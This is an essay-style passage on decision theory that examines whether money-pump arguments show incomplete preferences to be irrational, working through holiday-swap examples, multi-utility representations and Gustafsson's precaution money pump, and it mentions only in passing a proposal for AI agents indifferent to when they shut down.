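# Sure-Loss Arguments Against Incomplete Preferences, and Whether They Bind Agents That Plan Ahead

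## Incomplete preferences and decisions made in several steps

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and preferences. On the standard account, expected utility theory, the agent ranks its options as if it assigned a number to every outcome, weighted each number by the outcome's probability, and compared the totals. Preferences fit this account only if they satisfy several axioms. One of these, Completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. Many people seem comfortable violating it. For example, someone can weigh two job offers for weeks, prefer neither, and still deny that they are equally good.

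The usual argument that this is a fault appeals to sure loss. An agent suffers a sure loss when it ends up with an option it likes less than another it knew it could have secured. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms on these grounds, opens with an example that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A professor holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers an assistant post at $6,000 to the full professorship, an associate post at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the professor has the first contract back and is $60 poorer. A money pump is a sequence of offers that leads an agent to a sure loss through its own preferences.

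Few people want to defend circular preferences like the professor's. It is much less clear that an agent with mere gaps in its ranking can be led into a sure loss in the same way, particularly if it foresees the whole sequence of choices, remembers what it turned down, or follows a plan. The answer also matters for a proposal to build AI agents that have no preference about when they shut down.

### A holiday the agent cannot rank

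Suppose an agent can choose between a week's scuba diving (A) and a safari (B). It neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. A+ is the scuba holiday plus $50, A− is the scuba holiday minus $50, and B+ and B− are the same variants of the safari. The agent likes money, so it prefers A+ to A and A to A−. A version of an option that is slightly better in a respect the agent cares about, such as A+, is called a sweetening, and a version that is slightly worse in such a respect, such as A−, is called a souring.

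One basic relation, weak preference, is enough to define the rest. Gustafsson sets them out as follows:

- A ≿ B (weak preference): the agent finds A at least as good as B.
- A ≻ B (strict preference): A ≿ B, and not B ≿ A.
- A ∼ B (indifference): A ≿ B and B ≿ A.
- A ∥ B (a preferential gap): neither A ≿ B nor B ≿ A.

Completeness requires that X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X for every X and Y. In other words, there are no gaps. Options with a gap between them are also called "incomparable".

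*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that people have often defended Completeness by pointing out that "people, in the end, make choices". That is true but doesn't settle much, because our agent will go on one holiday or the other if it has to, and watching it board the plane doesn't show whether it was indifferent or had a gap. Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, was already worrying in 1954 about how to tell the two apart. *Constructive Decision Theory* also lists mundane reasons why a comparison can stay unresolved, such as indistinct options or the time and cost of working out an answer. More thought might close gaps of that kind, but the philosophical dispute is mostly about gaps that would remain.

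Gustafsson points out that relabeling all of an orthodox agent's indifference as gaps would make the agent no easier to exploit. For the dispute to matter, gaps must therefore differ from indifference in practice, and the natural candidate is how each responds to small changes in the options.

### The small-improvement test

Joseph Raz compared two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* credits Ruth Chang with the name "Small Improvement Argument". It traces versions about preference to a hint in Savage and to a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who attributed the argument to Howard Raiffa.

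The agent has no preference between holidays A and B. It prefers A+, which is A with an extra $50, to A, but it has no preference between A+ and B. If it were indifferent between A and B, it should prefer A+ to B, because A would be just as good as B. So it is not indifferent between A and B, and the only remaining possibility is a gap between them.

The test depends entirely on the step from "A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B" to "A+ ≻ B". This step is an instance of transitivity, the requirement that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z then X ≿ Z. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) prove that the test is valid for a given trio of options exactly when this one instance of transitivity holds among them. They also show that the test works with a small souring in place of an improvement, since an agent indifferent between A and B would have to prefer B to A−. It works with a neutral variant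 too, such as the same scuba week in a different but equally good hotel, if the agent has a strict preference between that variant and the safari. Each version relies on its own special case of transitivity.

If the fragment fails, the same observations fit a second ranking, on which the agent is indifferent between A and B, indifferent between A+ and B, and prefers A+ to A. That ranking is complete and contains no cycle of strict preferences. It also has optimal options, meaning options at least as good as everything else on offer (both A+ and B qualify). So an observer who knows only that the agent passed the test cannot conclude that its preferences are incomplete, and van Hees and colleagues reject the argument as a proof of incompleteness for this reason. Raleigh argues similarly in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that if we start from Completeness, the same judgements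 show that transitivity fails. Anyone who wants the usual conclusion first needs some independent reason to give up Completeness.

This probably does not help the defender of Completeness much, because the gapless ranking looks like the worse of the two. In that ranking, the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A+, yet strictly prefers A+ to A. This violates Suzumura consistency, which forbids a chain of weak preferences from X to Y if the agent strictly prefers Y to X. The ranking with gaps satisfies the condition trivially, since its only weak preference between distinct options among these three is for A+ over A. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that the test may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the underlying ranking is complete. They add that Suzumura consistency rules out money pumps. That seems right for pumps in which the agent weakly prefers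 whatever it trades for. But an agent can also swap options when it has no weak preference between them in either direction, and such swaps produce the two-trade loss at the centre of the dispute.

Other replies accept the judgements but describe them differently. Perhaps the agent has a complete ranking but can't discover it, or perhaps which ranking the agent has is vague. Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two things can compare in ways other than "better", "worse" and "equally good", and that hard cases may involve a fourth relation, being "on a par". This last proposal changes little for choices over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* notes that the difficulty arises whether the options are incomparable or on a par, because in both cases adding a small bonus to one option doesn't settle which is better.

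If we grant transitivity, the holiday agent has a gap between A and B. Gustafsson also needs to assume that gaps are symmetrical, meaning that if a gap remains when the scuba trip is made slightly worse, it should also remain when the safari is made worse by some small amount. The holiday agent meets this condition, because it has a gap between the two trips whichever one carries the $50 bonus or the $50 charge.

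### Several utility functions in place of one

An orthodox complete ranking is represented by a single utility function, which assigns each option a number. The standard way to represent an incomplete ranking is with a set of these functions. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) defines a set U of functions as representing a ranking when X ≿ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U. So the agent strictly prefers X to Y when X scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. If some functions score X higher and others score Y higher, the ranking has a gap.

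Two functions are enough for the holiday example. The first scores each option by how much a lover of the sea would enjoy it, and the second by how much a lover of wildlife would. On both, $50 is worth one point.

| | A− | A | A+ | B− | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (sea) | 9 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| u₂ (wildlife) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

A+ scores higher than A on both rows, so the agent prefers it. There is a gap between A and B because A scores 10 to B's 6 on the first row and 6 to B's 10 on the second. The gap remains when A+ replaces A, since A+ scores 11 to 6 and 7 to 10. But a large enough sum closes it. If each further $50 keeps adding a point, A with $200 added scores 14 and 10 against B's 6 and 10, and the agent prefers it. Money can therefore change what an agent with incomplete preferences prefers, even when a small amount does not.

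Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, show that this picture is quite general. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, and the set of prizes is mathematically well behaved (any finite set is), then some set of utility functions represents those preferences, with expected utility computed separately for each function. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions two psychological readings of this set. The agent may be unsure what its future tastes will be, or the "agent" may be a group whose members each have their own utility function.

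When chance is involved, using this device means taking a side in a dispute, as a puzzle from Caspar Hare shows. Someone tosses a fair coin. One ticket pays A+ on heads and B+ on tails; the other pays B on heads and A on tails. The first ticket has an expected score of 9 on both functions and the second has 8, so by the rule above the agent prefers the first. But however the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the prizes (A+ against B on heads, B+ against A on tails). Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, reject prospectism, the view that the agent should judge such tickets by their overall prospects, and defend a weak variant of the dominance principle that conflicts with it. The holiday trades involve no chance, so analysing them does not require settling this disagreement.

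### Choosing once

If a choice had to be optimal to be justified, an agent facing a single decision with a gap between A and B could not justify choosing either, because neither is at least as good as the other. The usual rule is a weaker one called maximality, which the economist Amartya Sen contrasts with optimization. Under maximality, the agent can choose any option as long as it prefers no other available option to it. Gustafsson adopts a version of this rule in which neither choice at a gap is irrational and neither is positively permitted. He says that nothing in his discussion depends on this refinement.

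Under maximality, the agent may choose either option when only A and B are available. When A+ is also available, the agent may choose A+ or B but not A, because it prefers A+ to A. If A+ is then removed, A becomes acceptable again. This is harmless and obviously correct for a single decision, but it needs more care when offers arrive one at a time, because A+ may be gone by the time the agent considers A.

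Not everyone accepts maximality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang holds that some positive relation between the options must justify a rational choice, and that "neither is worse" is not such a relation. Still, most of the debate about money pumps assumes maximality and concerns what happens when an agent applies it repeatedly.

### Trees, plans and four ways of choosing

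A decision made in several steps can be drawn as a tree. Each node is a point at which the agent chooses, and each branch leaving it is an option that leads to another node or a final outcome. A plan specifies what to do at each node the agent would reach by following it, so each plan leads to one outcome if chance plays no part. A plan is dominated if the agent strictly prefers the outcome of another available plan. The money in a money pump is only a convenient way to make a plan dominated. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes this point about circular preferences, where the trouble is that they lead the agent to a dominated strategy, whether or not the loss is in money.

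In a small decision tree, the agent starts with a voucher for the scuba holiday. At node 1, today, it can keep the voucher or pay $50 to turn it into a fixed booking, which gives it A− and leaves no further choice. If it keeps the voucher, it reaches node 2 next month, where it can use the voucher for the scuba holiday (A) or exchange it for a quiet week at home (H). The three available plans therefore result in A−, A and H. Today the agent prefers A to A− and A− to H, but it knows that by next month, after a hard stretch at work, it will prefer H to A.

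A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last. At node 1 it compares a free scuba holiday with one for $50, and keeps the voucher. At node 2 it compares the scuba holiday with a week at home, and stays at home.

A naive agent, unlike a myopic one, compares whole plans. Of the three, it most prefers "keep the voucher, then dive", so it keeps the voucher without considering whether it will stick to the plan. Next month it compares the remaining plans, finds that it would now rather stay at home, and does so. Both agents reach the same outcome here, but in other cases they can differ. If the voucher were for a week at home, with a free upgrade to scuba available next month, the myopic agent would compare A− with H today and pay the $50, while the naive agent would wait for the upgrade and then not take it.

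A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. It predicts its last choice, treats the branch leading there as worth whatever that choice would yield, and works back to the present. Here it predicts that it would choose H at node 2, so keeping the voucher today means a week at home. Its choice at node 1 is therefore between A− and H, and it pays the $50. By today's preferences the agent has followed a dominated plan, since A was available for free. The agent would reply that it had no way of getting A, given what it knew about itself.

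A resolute agent gets A, because it adopts the plan "keep the voucher, then dive" and dives next month because that was the plan. It is controversial whether an agent has any reason to honour a plan it no longer wants to carry out. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach from its current node, which implies that the agent has no such reason.

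### What a gap does to backward induction

The agent's tastes changed between nodes in that example, which is the easiest way to show how the four procedures differ. In the arguments about incomplete preferences, the agent's tastes stay fixed, and the difficulty arises because the agent does not rank every pair of options.

In a variant of the same tree, the safari replaces the week at home and there is no hard month at work. Node 1 is now a choice between A− for certain and keeping a voucher that the agent can use next month for A or for B. The sophisticated agent tries to predict what it would do at node 2, but it can't do so from its preferences, because maximality allows both options. Gustafsson cites a distinction between choosing and picking, on which an agent that is indifferent or has a preference gap can only pick. Backward induction needs a definite result to carry back to node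 1, but here the agent might end up with either holiday.

Indifference between A and B also leaves the later pick open, but the agent doesn't need to predict it. Since A and B would be equally good, the voucher would be better than A− whichever one the agent picked. With a gap between A and B, the prediction matters, because the voucher is better than A− if the agent will pick A but incomparable with A− if it will pick B.

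In this tree the agent can safely keep the voucher, since neither A nor B is worse than A−. But suppose the certain option at node 1 is A+, the scuba holiday plus $50. If the agent keeps the voucher and later picks A, it ends up with an outcome it likes less than the A+ it could have had, even though its preferences allowed it to pick A.

The agent might instead predict its choice from a tie-breaking rule. Perhaps it knows that it always breaks such ties in favour of animals. Then it can be sure that the voucher will end in B, and it has no preference between B and A+, so keeping the voucher looks acceptable. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects that if only the options still available matter at node 2, the agent could break its rule there without being irrational. On that view, the agent should treat A as a possible outcome. Keeping the voucher could then end in something worse than A+ but not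 in anything the agent prefers to A+, so it should take A+ now.

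## How an agent that looks only at the present trade can lose

A myopic agent considers only the current offer, so it doesn't predict what it will do with the voucher. Defenders and critics of Completeness agree that such an agent can lose money through a preferential gap without ever acting against its preferences. They disagree about whether the gap or the myopia is at fault.

### Two swaps that cost $50

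Suppose the holiday agent holds the scuba trip (A), and a broker announces two offers. Today the agent can swap the scuba trip for the safari (B). If it does, tomorrow it can swap the safari for the scuba trip minus $50 (A−). The agent will end up with A, B or A−. Gustafsson calls this arrangement the Single-Souring Money Pump, because it includes a slightly worse version of only one of the two options.

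Today the agent compares A with B and has a gap between them, so under maximality it may swap. Tomorrow it compares B with A−. On the two utility functions from the holiday example, B scores 6 for the sea and 10 for wildlife, while A− scores 9 and 5, so there is a gap here too and the agent may swap again. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the diving holiday it started with and $50 less. It strictly prefers A to A−, and it could have kept A by doing nothing.

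An equally shortsighted agent that was indifferent between A and B would not lose in this way. It might make the first swap, but it would then prefer B to A− and refuse the second. More generally, if one utility function represents an agent's preferences and the agent never accepts a trade that lowers its score, no series of trades can leave it with a lower score than it started with. An agent with two utility functions has no such guarantee if it accepts trades that raise one score and lower the other. The first swap takes the holiday agent from 10 and 6 to 6 and 10, and the second takes it to 9 and 5. Each swap raises one score, but together they lower both scores by a point.

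### Repeating the swaps

How much the broker can take depends on whether the agent gets the charge back when it returns to the safari. Suppose first that it does, because the charge applies only to the scuba trip. The broker can offer the scuba trip at a $50 charge, take it back in exchange for the plain safari, offer it again at $100, and so on. At $150 the scuba trip scores 7 and 3 against the safari's 6 and 10, so there is still a gap between them. At $200 it scores 6 and 2, so the agent prefers the safari and refuses.

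The loss therefore stays below $200, the width of the gap on this side. Here repetition doesn't help the broker, who could have asked for $150 in the first round.

Now suppose that the broker charges $50 for every swap and never gives any of it back. Both trips then get worse in turn:

| Swaps made | Agent holds | Total paid | Sea score | Wildlife score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | scuba | $0 | 10 | 6 |
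| 1 | safari | $50 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | scuba | $100 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | safari | $150 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | scuba | $200 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | safari | $250 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | scuba | $300 | 4 | 0 |

Changing trips lowers one score by four points and raises the other by four, and the $50 charge takes a further point off both. So at every swap one score falls by five and the other rises by three. The agent faces a gap each time, so it may always swap again. After four swaps it holds something it likes less than either trip without charges, but a myopic agent doesn't make that comparison. The gap itself doesn't limit the losses, though in practice they would end because the agent would run out of money, and $50 matters more to someone who has little left.

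### Where the argument came from

Gustafsson credits the two-swap case to Ruth Chang. In *Introduction* (1997), which opens a volume on incommensurability and practical reason, Chang imagines being about to drink a cup of freshly brewed tea when someone offers to swap it for coffee. She accepts, and the same person then offers to swap the coffee for tea that is not quite so hot or fresh. She supposes that coffee is incomparable in taste with either cup of tea, so each swap could be justified, yet together they replace hot tea with warm tea. A person who made enough choices this way would end up with a life "barely worth living". Chang calls such people "merit pumps".

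Chang was defending comparativism, the view that a justified choice always depends on a comparison of the alternatives. She was not attacking Completeness as an axiom about preferences. Some of her opponents thought that people could justifiably choose between incomparable things, for example by following a norm or simply exercising the will. Chang challenged them to explain, without resorting to an ad hoc rule, how practical reason stops people from becoming merit pumps. She regarded this as the less serious of her two challenges, but much of the later debate is about whether a well-motivated rule can do this.

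The drinks example could suggest that the trouble lies in paying to get back something one used to own. A more general principle, which Gustafsson attributes to works by John Broome from 1999 and 2000, does not depend on ownership. It applies to someone who knows which choices are coming, passes up an option, and later takes a soured version of that option when something else was available. On this principle, the sequence as a whole violates a requirement of rationality, whichever option the person started with. (Whether any single step in it must then be irrational is a further question.)

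For example, suppose the agent starts with the safari. On Monday it declines a free swap for the scuba trip, and on Tuesday it pays $50 to make the same swap. It has traded only once and has not bought back anything it had owned. It ends with the scuba trip less $50 (A−) when it could have had the scuba trip for free (A), though neither decision went against a preference.

In *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* (2007), Peterson used a money pump against the idea that two things can be "on a par", which is Chang's account of hard comparisons. His central premise is that value guides choice, so choosing the less valuable of two things is not permitted. He argued that, given this and a few other plausible premises, an agent that treats options as on a par can be exploited.

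Gustafsson replies that Peterson tacitly assumes that the agent is myopic. Peterson needs the first swap to be permissible, and it clearly is if the agent considers only A and B. But an agent that looks ahead also sees that A− might follow, and this may give it a reason to keep A. Gustafsson himself wants to establish Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps, and he goes on to construct an argument meant to apply to agents with foresight.

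He has a similar complaint about the usual money pump for circular preferences. If the agent doesn't know what offers are coming, it can lose to someone who does know without being irrational. If it does know, it can see that some of the trades are not in its interest. I think the same dilemma greatly weakens the myopic argument against gaps. The myopic holiday agent heard both offers at the start but made its first decision as though it had heard only one, which is a defect whatever its preferences are.

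### What an exploiter can count on

The professor with circular preferences strictly prefers each new contract to the one before, even after paying the dean's fee. If the professor is myopic, rationality requires every swap. Gustafsson calls such a money pump "forcing", using a distinction he and Nicolas Espinoza introduced in 2010. In a non-forcing pump, every losing step is rationally permitted, but at least one is not required.

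The single-souring pump is non-forcing, because the agent may keep A today and, if it takes B, may keep B tomorrow. Some philosophers, such as Peterson, would add that rationality positively permits each swap. Gustafsson denies this, so he classes the pump as "non-prohibiting" rather than "permitting". On either view, the agent can reach the loss without making a forbidden swap.

This makes the pump a poor way to make money. If the agent keeps B, the broker has exchanged a safari for a diving trip and collected no money, which could be a bad deal for a broker who values the safari more. If the agent decides each trade by tossing a fair coin, it keeps A half the time, ends up with B a quarter of the time, and pays the $50 only a quarter of the time. Gustafsson accepts that non-forcing pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes, although they may still be a problem for the agent.

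A broker could improve these odds by repeatedly offering A− for B. If the agent tosses a new coin at every offer, the chance that it refuses ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand. So a non-forcing pump can still be very likely to succeed against an agent that picks afresh every time. But the agent's preferences don't require it to toss coins. It could instead follow a rule that settles what to do at gaps and never conflicts with its preferences. The obvious candidate is to keep what it has.

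### Refusing every doubtful swap

One way to make this precise is the myopic veto rule, under which the agent turns down a trade if any of its utility functions gives the offer a lower score than the agent's current holding. The agent is like a committee in which one member loves the sea, another loves wildlife, and each can veto any trade they score as worse. Setting aside exact ties, the agent trades only when it prefers the offer to what it holds.

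The rule protects the agent from the single-souring pump. Swapping A for B would lower the sea score from 10 to 6, so the sea lover vetoes the swap and the agent keeps A. The rule also protects the agent from any longer series of swaps, including the one in the table above, because no trade the agent accepts lowers either score. The agent can therefore never end up with something it likes less than what it started with.

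The agent can still end up with something it likes less than what it could have obtained. In the single-sweetening case, it again holds the scuba trip (A) and can swap it today for the safari (B). This time, if it takes B, it can swap B tomorrow for the scuba trip plus $50 (A+), so two free swaps would gain it $50. Under the veto rule, the agent refuses the first swap because the sea score would fall from 10 to 6. If it had been given the safari, it would refuse the second swap too, because moving from B to A+ would lower the wildlife score from 10 to 7.

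So the agent stays with A when it could have had A+, which it strictly prefers. It has lost nothing it owned, but it has followed a dominated plan. A myopic agent decides about the first swap by comparing only A with B, so it would refuse that swap even if the second one led to the scuba trip plus $5,000 instead of $50.

The two simplest habits therefore fail in opposite cases:

| Habit when facing a gap | A, then B, then A− | A, then B, then A+ |
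|---|---|---|
| Always swap | ends with A−, could have kept A | ends with A+ |
| Always hold | ends with A | ends with A, could have reached A+ |

At the first step, the agent has A and is offered B in both cases. Whether it would do well to keep A depends on an offer it isn't considering.

The sweetening case is weaker evidence against gaps than the souring case, because myopic agents with complete preferences forgo gains too. Suppose such an agent holds A and can swap it for A− today, then swap A− for A+ tomorrow. It prefers A to A−, so it refuses today's swap and misses the $50, just as the veto agent did. The souring case is different because even a myopic agent, if its preferences are complete and transitive, can't make two swaps that each look acceptable and end up with something it likes less than what it had.

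The holiday agent could handle both cases without foresight by accepting every swap between the two trips that costs nothing and refusing every swap that costs money. In the souring case it would take B and refuse A−, and in the sweetening case it would go on to A+. But an agent with this habit always chooses B over A− and A+ over B, as it would if it were indifferent between the two trips, so its trades between them would no longer reveal a gap in its preferences.

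## The view that foresight does not protect the agent

An agent with foresight can escape the two-swap pump by keeping the scuba trip (A), since swapping it for the safari (B) might leave the agent with the scuba trip minus $50 (A−). Gustafsson argues that it would be irrational for an agent with foresight not to keep A. He then describes four offers under which an agent that takes the same precaution has to pay for a holiday it could have kept for free.

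His wider project depends on this argument because his arguments for transitivity and the remaining axioms of expected utility theory all assume Completeness. This argument uses none of the other axioms.

### When neither branch is safe

Gustafsson takes an older example from a 1988 work by the economist Peter Hammond. In it, the agent has no safe option like keeping A. It again holds the scuba trip, and today it has to decide which of two choices it will face tomorrow:

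- the safari (B) or the scuba trip minus $50 (A−);
- the scuba trip (A) or the safari minus $50 (B−).

Gustafsson calls this the Dual-Souring Money Pump. The agent has a preferential gap between the options in each pair, so tomorrow it may take either of them. If it takes A−, it could have had A, which it prefers, by choosing the other pair today. Likewise, if it takes B−, it could have had B. Looking ahead doesn't help the agent decide between the pairs, because each contains a souring of something in the other.

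But the agent need not take a soured option. It may also take B from one pair or A from the other, and then it pays nothing. If it tosses a fair coin for each decision, it gets each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time, so it pays $50 half the time. In the single-souring pump, a coin-tossing agent paid only a quarter of the time.

But the broker doesn't do twice as well. When the agent ends up with B−, the broker has given up a safari for a scuba trip and $50, which is a bad deal if the safari was worth much more. The broker gets $50 for nothing only when the agent ends up with A−, which still happens just a quarter of the time. Gustafsson therefore doesn't consider this a plausible way to exploit anyone. To build a forcing pump, he needs a principle about what an agent should do now when its preferences don't determine what it will choose later.

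### The precaution principle

Gustafsson calls his principle Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent can either take X now or go on to a choice between Y and X−, where X− is a souring of X. The agent must take X if:

- it prefers X to X−;
- it does not prefer Y to X−; and
- it knows in advance what choices it faces.

The condition about Y picks out the risky cases. If the agent preferred Y to X−, it could count on itself to choose Y later and could safely go on. In the two-swap pump, X is the scuba trip and Y is the safari. The agent has a gap between the safari and the scuba trip minus $50, so it must keep the scuba trip.

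This sounds like ordinary prudence, but Gustafsson does not rest the principle on that. He derives it from four premises:

- Decision-tree separability: whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.
- The irrationality of single sourings: Broome's principle that knowingly passing up X and later taking X− over something else is irrational as a sequence.
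- Rational decomposition: if a sequence of choices violates a requirement of rationality, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not themselves irrational, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Future-choice independence: whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what the agent actually goes on to choose. The same holds for its present beliefs and preferences.

Suppose an agent with no irrational beliefs or preferences swaps A for B today.

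1. Imagine that tomorrow it goes on to swap B for A−. It would have passed up A and then taken a souring of A, so the two swaps together would be irrational.
2. By rational decomposition, at least one of the two swaps would be irrational.
3. It can't be tomorrow's swap. The agent can no longer get A by then, so by separability only B and A− matter, and it doesn't prefer B to A−.
4. Today's swap would therefore be the irrational one.
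5. By future-choice independence, today's swap can't be irrational merely because of what the agent does tomorrow. So it is irrational even if the agent never takes A−.

The derivation starts from a choice that the agent may never make, so Gustafsson has to show that the agent's beliefs and preferences would be just as rational if it did make that choice. He argues that an agent that chose differently tomorrow would still have had the same past, including the same beliefs and preferences. Future-choice independence then implies that if those beliefs and preferences are rational in the actual case, they would also be rational if the agent chose differently.

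### Why blame the first swap?

The argument for rational decomposition is that an agent can't choose a whole sequence at once, only one act at a time. If none of those acts is irrational, it is hard to see what makes the sequence irrational, or how a rule against the sequence could have helped the agent avoid it. The rule could apply at the last step, where the agent can still avoid completing the sequence, but Gustafsson points out that this would make the last step irrational, which is consistent with rational decomposition.

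The reply still matters because it locates the mistake in tomorrow's swap rather than today's. One way to defend the reply is by forward induction, which here means choosing on the assumption that one's own past choices were rational. If today's swap was rational, the agent must keep the safari tomorrow, since taking A− would mean that today's swap was a mistake.

Gustafsson objects that tomorrow the agent has no reason to care whether today's swap was rational. In a game with several players, assuming that the others' past moves were rational can help a player predict their next ones. But the holiday agent is making its last choice, so it has no later moves to predict. Gustafsson regards the lost chance to keep A as a sunk cost.

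Gustafsson also argues that the agent would regret only the first swap. If it ended up with A−, it would wish it had kept A, which it gave up in that swap. In the second swap it gave up only B, which it doesn't prefer to A−. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden argued in 1987 that agents can avoid money pumps by never paying for an option when they would regret having turned it down for free. Gustafsson replies that the agent knows it won't regret the second swap, so a wish to avoid regret gives it no reason to refuse that swap.

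Future-choice independence is needed because the agent might keep the safari. In a 2016 work, Gustafsson argued that taking A− makes the earlier swap irrational, but that the swap would have been permissible if the agent had kept B. He now rejects this view because it makes the rationality of today's choice depend on future events. He still allows that what the agent now believes about tomorrow can affect what is rational today, and denies only that what it will actually do tomorrow can.

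The derivation does not depend on what the agent believes it will pick, so it applies even to an agent that knows it always breaks ties in favour of the safari. Such an agent must still keep A, even though it is sure nothing will go wrong.

Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling. As with the voucher, only a requirement to stick to the tie-breaking rule would help this agent. But separability, which he defends separately, rules out such a requirement.

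He also offers a more general rule, precautionary backward induction. The rationally allowed outcomes of an option are those the agent could reach by taking it and then making only choices that are not irrational. It is irrational to choose one option over another if both of these conditions hold:

- some allowed outcome of the first is less preferred than some allowed outcome of the second; and
- no allowed outcome of the second is less preferred than any allowed outcome of the first.

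By this reasoning, the voucher holder had to take the scuba trip plus $50. The rule also forbids the first of the two swaps, because that swap could leave the agent with something it likes less than A but nothing it likes more. Gustafsson considers his argument for this general rule slightly less conclusive than his derivation of the narrower principle.

Neither principle helps in Hammond's example. The narrower one doesn't apply, because the agent can't take any holiday today. The general one doesn't determine which branch to take. A− is worse than A and B− is worse than B, so each branch has an allowed outcome that is worse than one on the other.

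### Four offers

Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump exploits this caution. The agent starts with the scuba trip, and the broker tells it in advance about four offers. The broker then makes the offers one at a time, stopping if the agent accepts one.

| Offer | What the agent gets by accepting | Sea score | Wildlife score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scuba minus $50 (A−) | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | scuba minus $100 (A−−) | 8 | 4 |
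| 3 | safari (B) | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | safari minus $50 (B−) | 5 | 9 |
| none accepted | scuba (A) | 10 | 6 |

The agent can keep the scuba trip for free by refusing every offer. It reasons backwards from the last offer to decide whether to refuse the first.

At offer 4, it would choose between B− and A. There is a gap between them, so it might take either.

At offer 3, the agent could take the safari (B) for free. If it refused, it would reach offer 4, where it might take the safari minus $50 (B−). It couldn't count on itself to refuse that offer, because it doesn't prefer A to B−. By the precaution principle, it must therefore take B at offer 3.

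At offer 2, the agent therefore expects that refusing would lead to B, so its choice is in effect between A−− and B. It has a gap between these too, and might pay the $100 or refuse.

At offer 1, the agent could pay $50 and keep the scuba trip. If it refused, it might later pay $100 for the same trip. Refusing could also lead to the safari, which it doesn't prefer to A−−. By the precaution principle, it must therefore accept the first offer.

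The agent therefore pays $50 to keep a holiday it could have kept for free, so the broker takes no risk, unlike in Hammond's example. The pump is forcing because rationality requires the agent to make the choice that leads to the loss.

The narrow principle, as Gustafsson states it, covers a choice between taking X and facing one further choice between Y and X−. At offer 1 the agent faces up to three more offers, so the principle doesn't apply directly. Backward induction makes it applicable by replacing everything after offer 2 with its predicted result, B. The argument therefore works only if the agent both takes precautions and trusts its predictions about the precautions it will take later.

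Gustafsson can point out that an agent with no gap in its preferences would avoid the loss. An agent that cared only about the sea scores would refuse all four offers and keep the scuba trip, and one that cared only about the wildlife scores would refuse the first two and take the safari. An agent indifferent between the two trips would end up with one of them at no charge, since it would prefer both to A−−.

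This comparison also poses a problem for him. If we treat the agent as a committee of a sea lover and a wildlife lover, the precaution principle requires the committee to accept the first offer, even though each member would refuse it when deciding alone. Critics of the argument can take this as evidence against the principle rather than against the gap.

### Offers that only an irrational agent would hear

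An agent that reasons backwards usually predicts what it will do at a later point by assuming that it will still be rational when it gets there. This assumption is a problem if the agent could only reach that point by doing something irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call it implausible that the agent would go on choosing rationally, and trusting its future rationality, at such points.

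The case of the professor with circular preferences shows how to avoid the problem. Suppose the professor holds the full professorship and the dean makes three offers in order: first to let the professor keep it for $20, then to switch to the associate post, then to switch to the assistant post. As before, the dealing ends when the professor accepts an offer.

At the last offer, the professor would take the assistant post because they prefer it to the full professorship. At the middle offer, they would therefore take the associate post, which they prefer to the assistant post. At the start, the choice is in effect between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. If the professor would pay at least $20 to have the full professorship rather than the associate post, they pay the dean at once.

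This reasoning includes a prediction about the last offer, which the professor would hear only after irrationally refusing the associate post. Suppose we don't assume that the professor would be rational there, and it might refuse the assistant post by mistake and keep the full professorship. If it would do so, refusing the associate post would be rational, since that would lead to something better. But then the professor could reach the last offer without having done anything irrational, so we should expect it to choose rationally there after all.

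The argument therefore needs only the weaker assumption that, at any point the agent can reach without choosing irrationally, it is rational and trusts itself to be rational at other such points. Gustafsson shows that this assumption is enough for any problem in which every choice prescribed by backward induction ends the sequence. He calls these problems BI-terminating.

The Precaution Money Pump isn't BI-terminating, because backward induction allows the agent to refuse offer 2 and continue to offer 3. Gustafsson nevertheless shows that the weaker assumption is enough here too. He rules out the possible paths one at a time, starting with the longest:

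1. Suppose the agent could reach offer 4 without an irrational refusal. It would then be rational at every point and might take either A or B− at the end, so the precaution principle would forbid it to refuse offer 3. But it could reach offer 4 only by refusing offer 3. So at least one of the first three refusals is irrational.
2. Suppose it could reach offer 3 without an irrational refusal. The irrational refusal must then be that of offer 3, so it would take B there. At offer 2, it might then end up with either A−− or B, so the precaution principle would forbid it to refuse offer 1. But it could reach offer 3 only by first refusing offer 1. So at least one of the first two refusals is irrational.
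3. Suppose it could reach offer 2 without an irrational refusal. The irrational refusal must then be that of offer 2, so it would take A−−. Refusing offer 1 would therefore mean paying $100 instead of $50 for the same trip, which is irrational. But it could reach offer 2 only by refusing offer 1.

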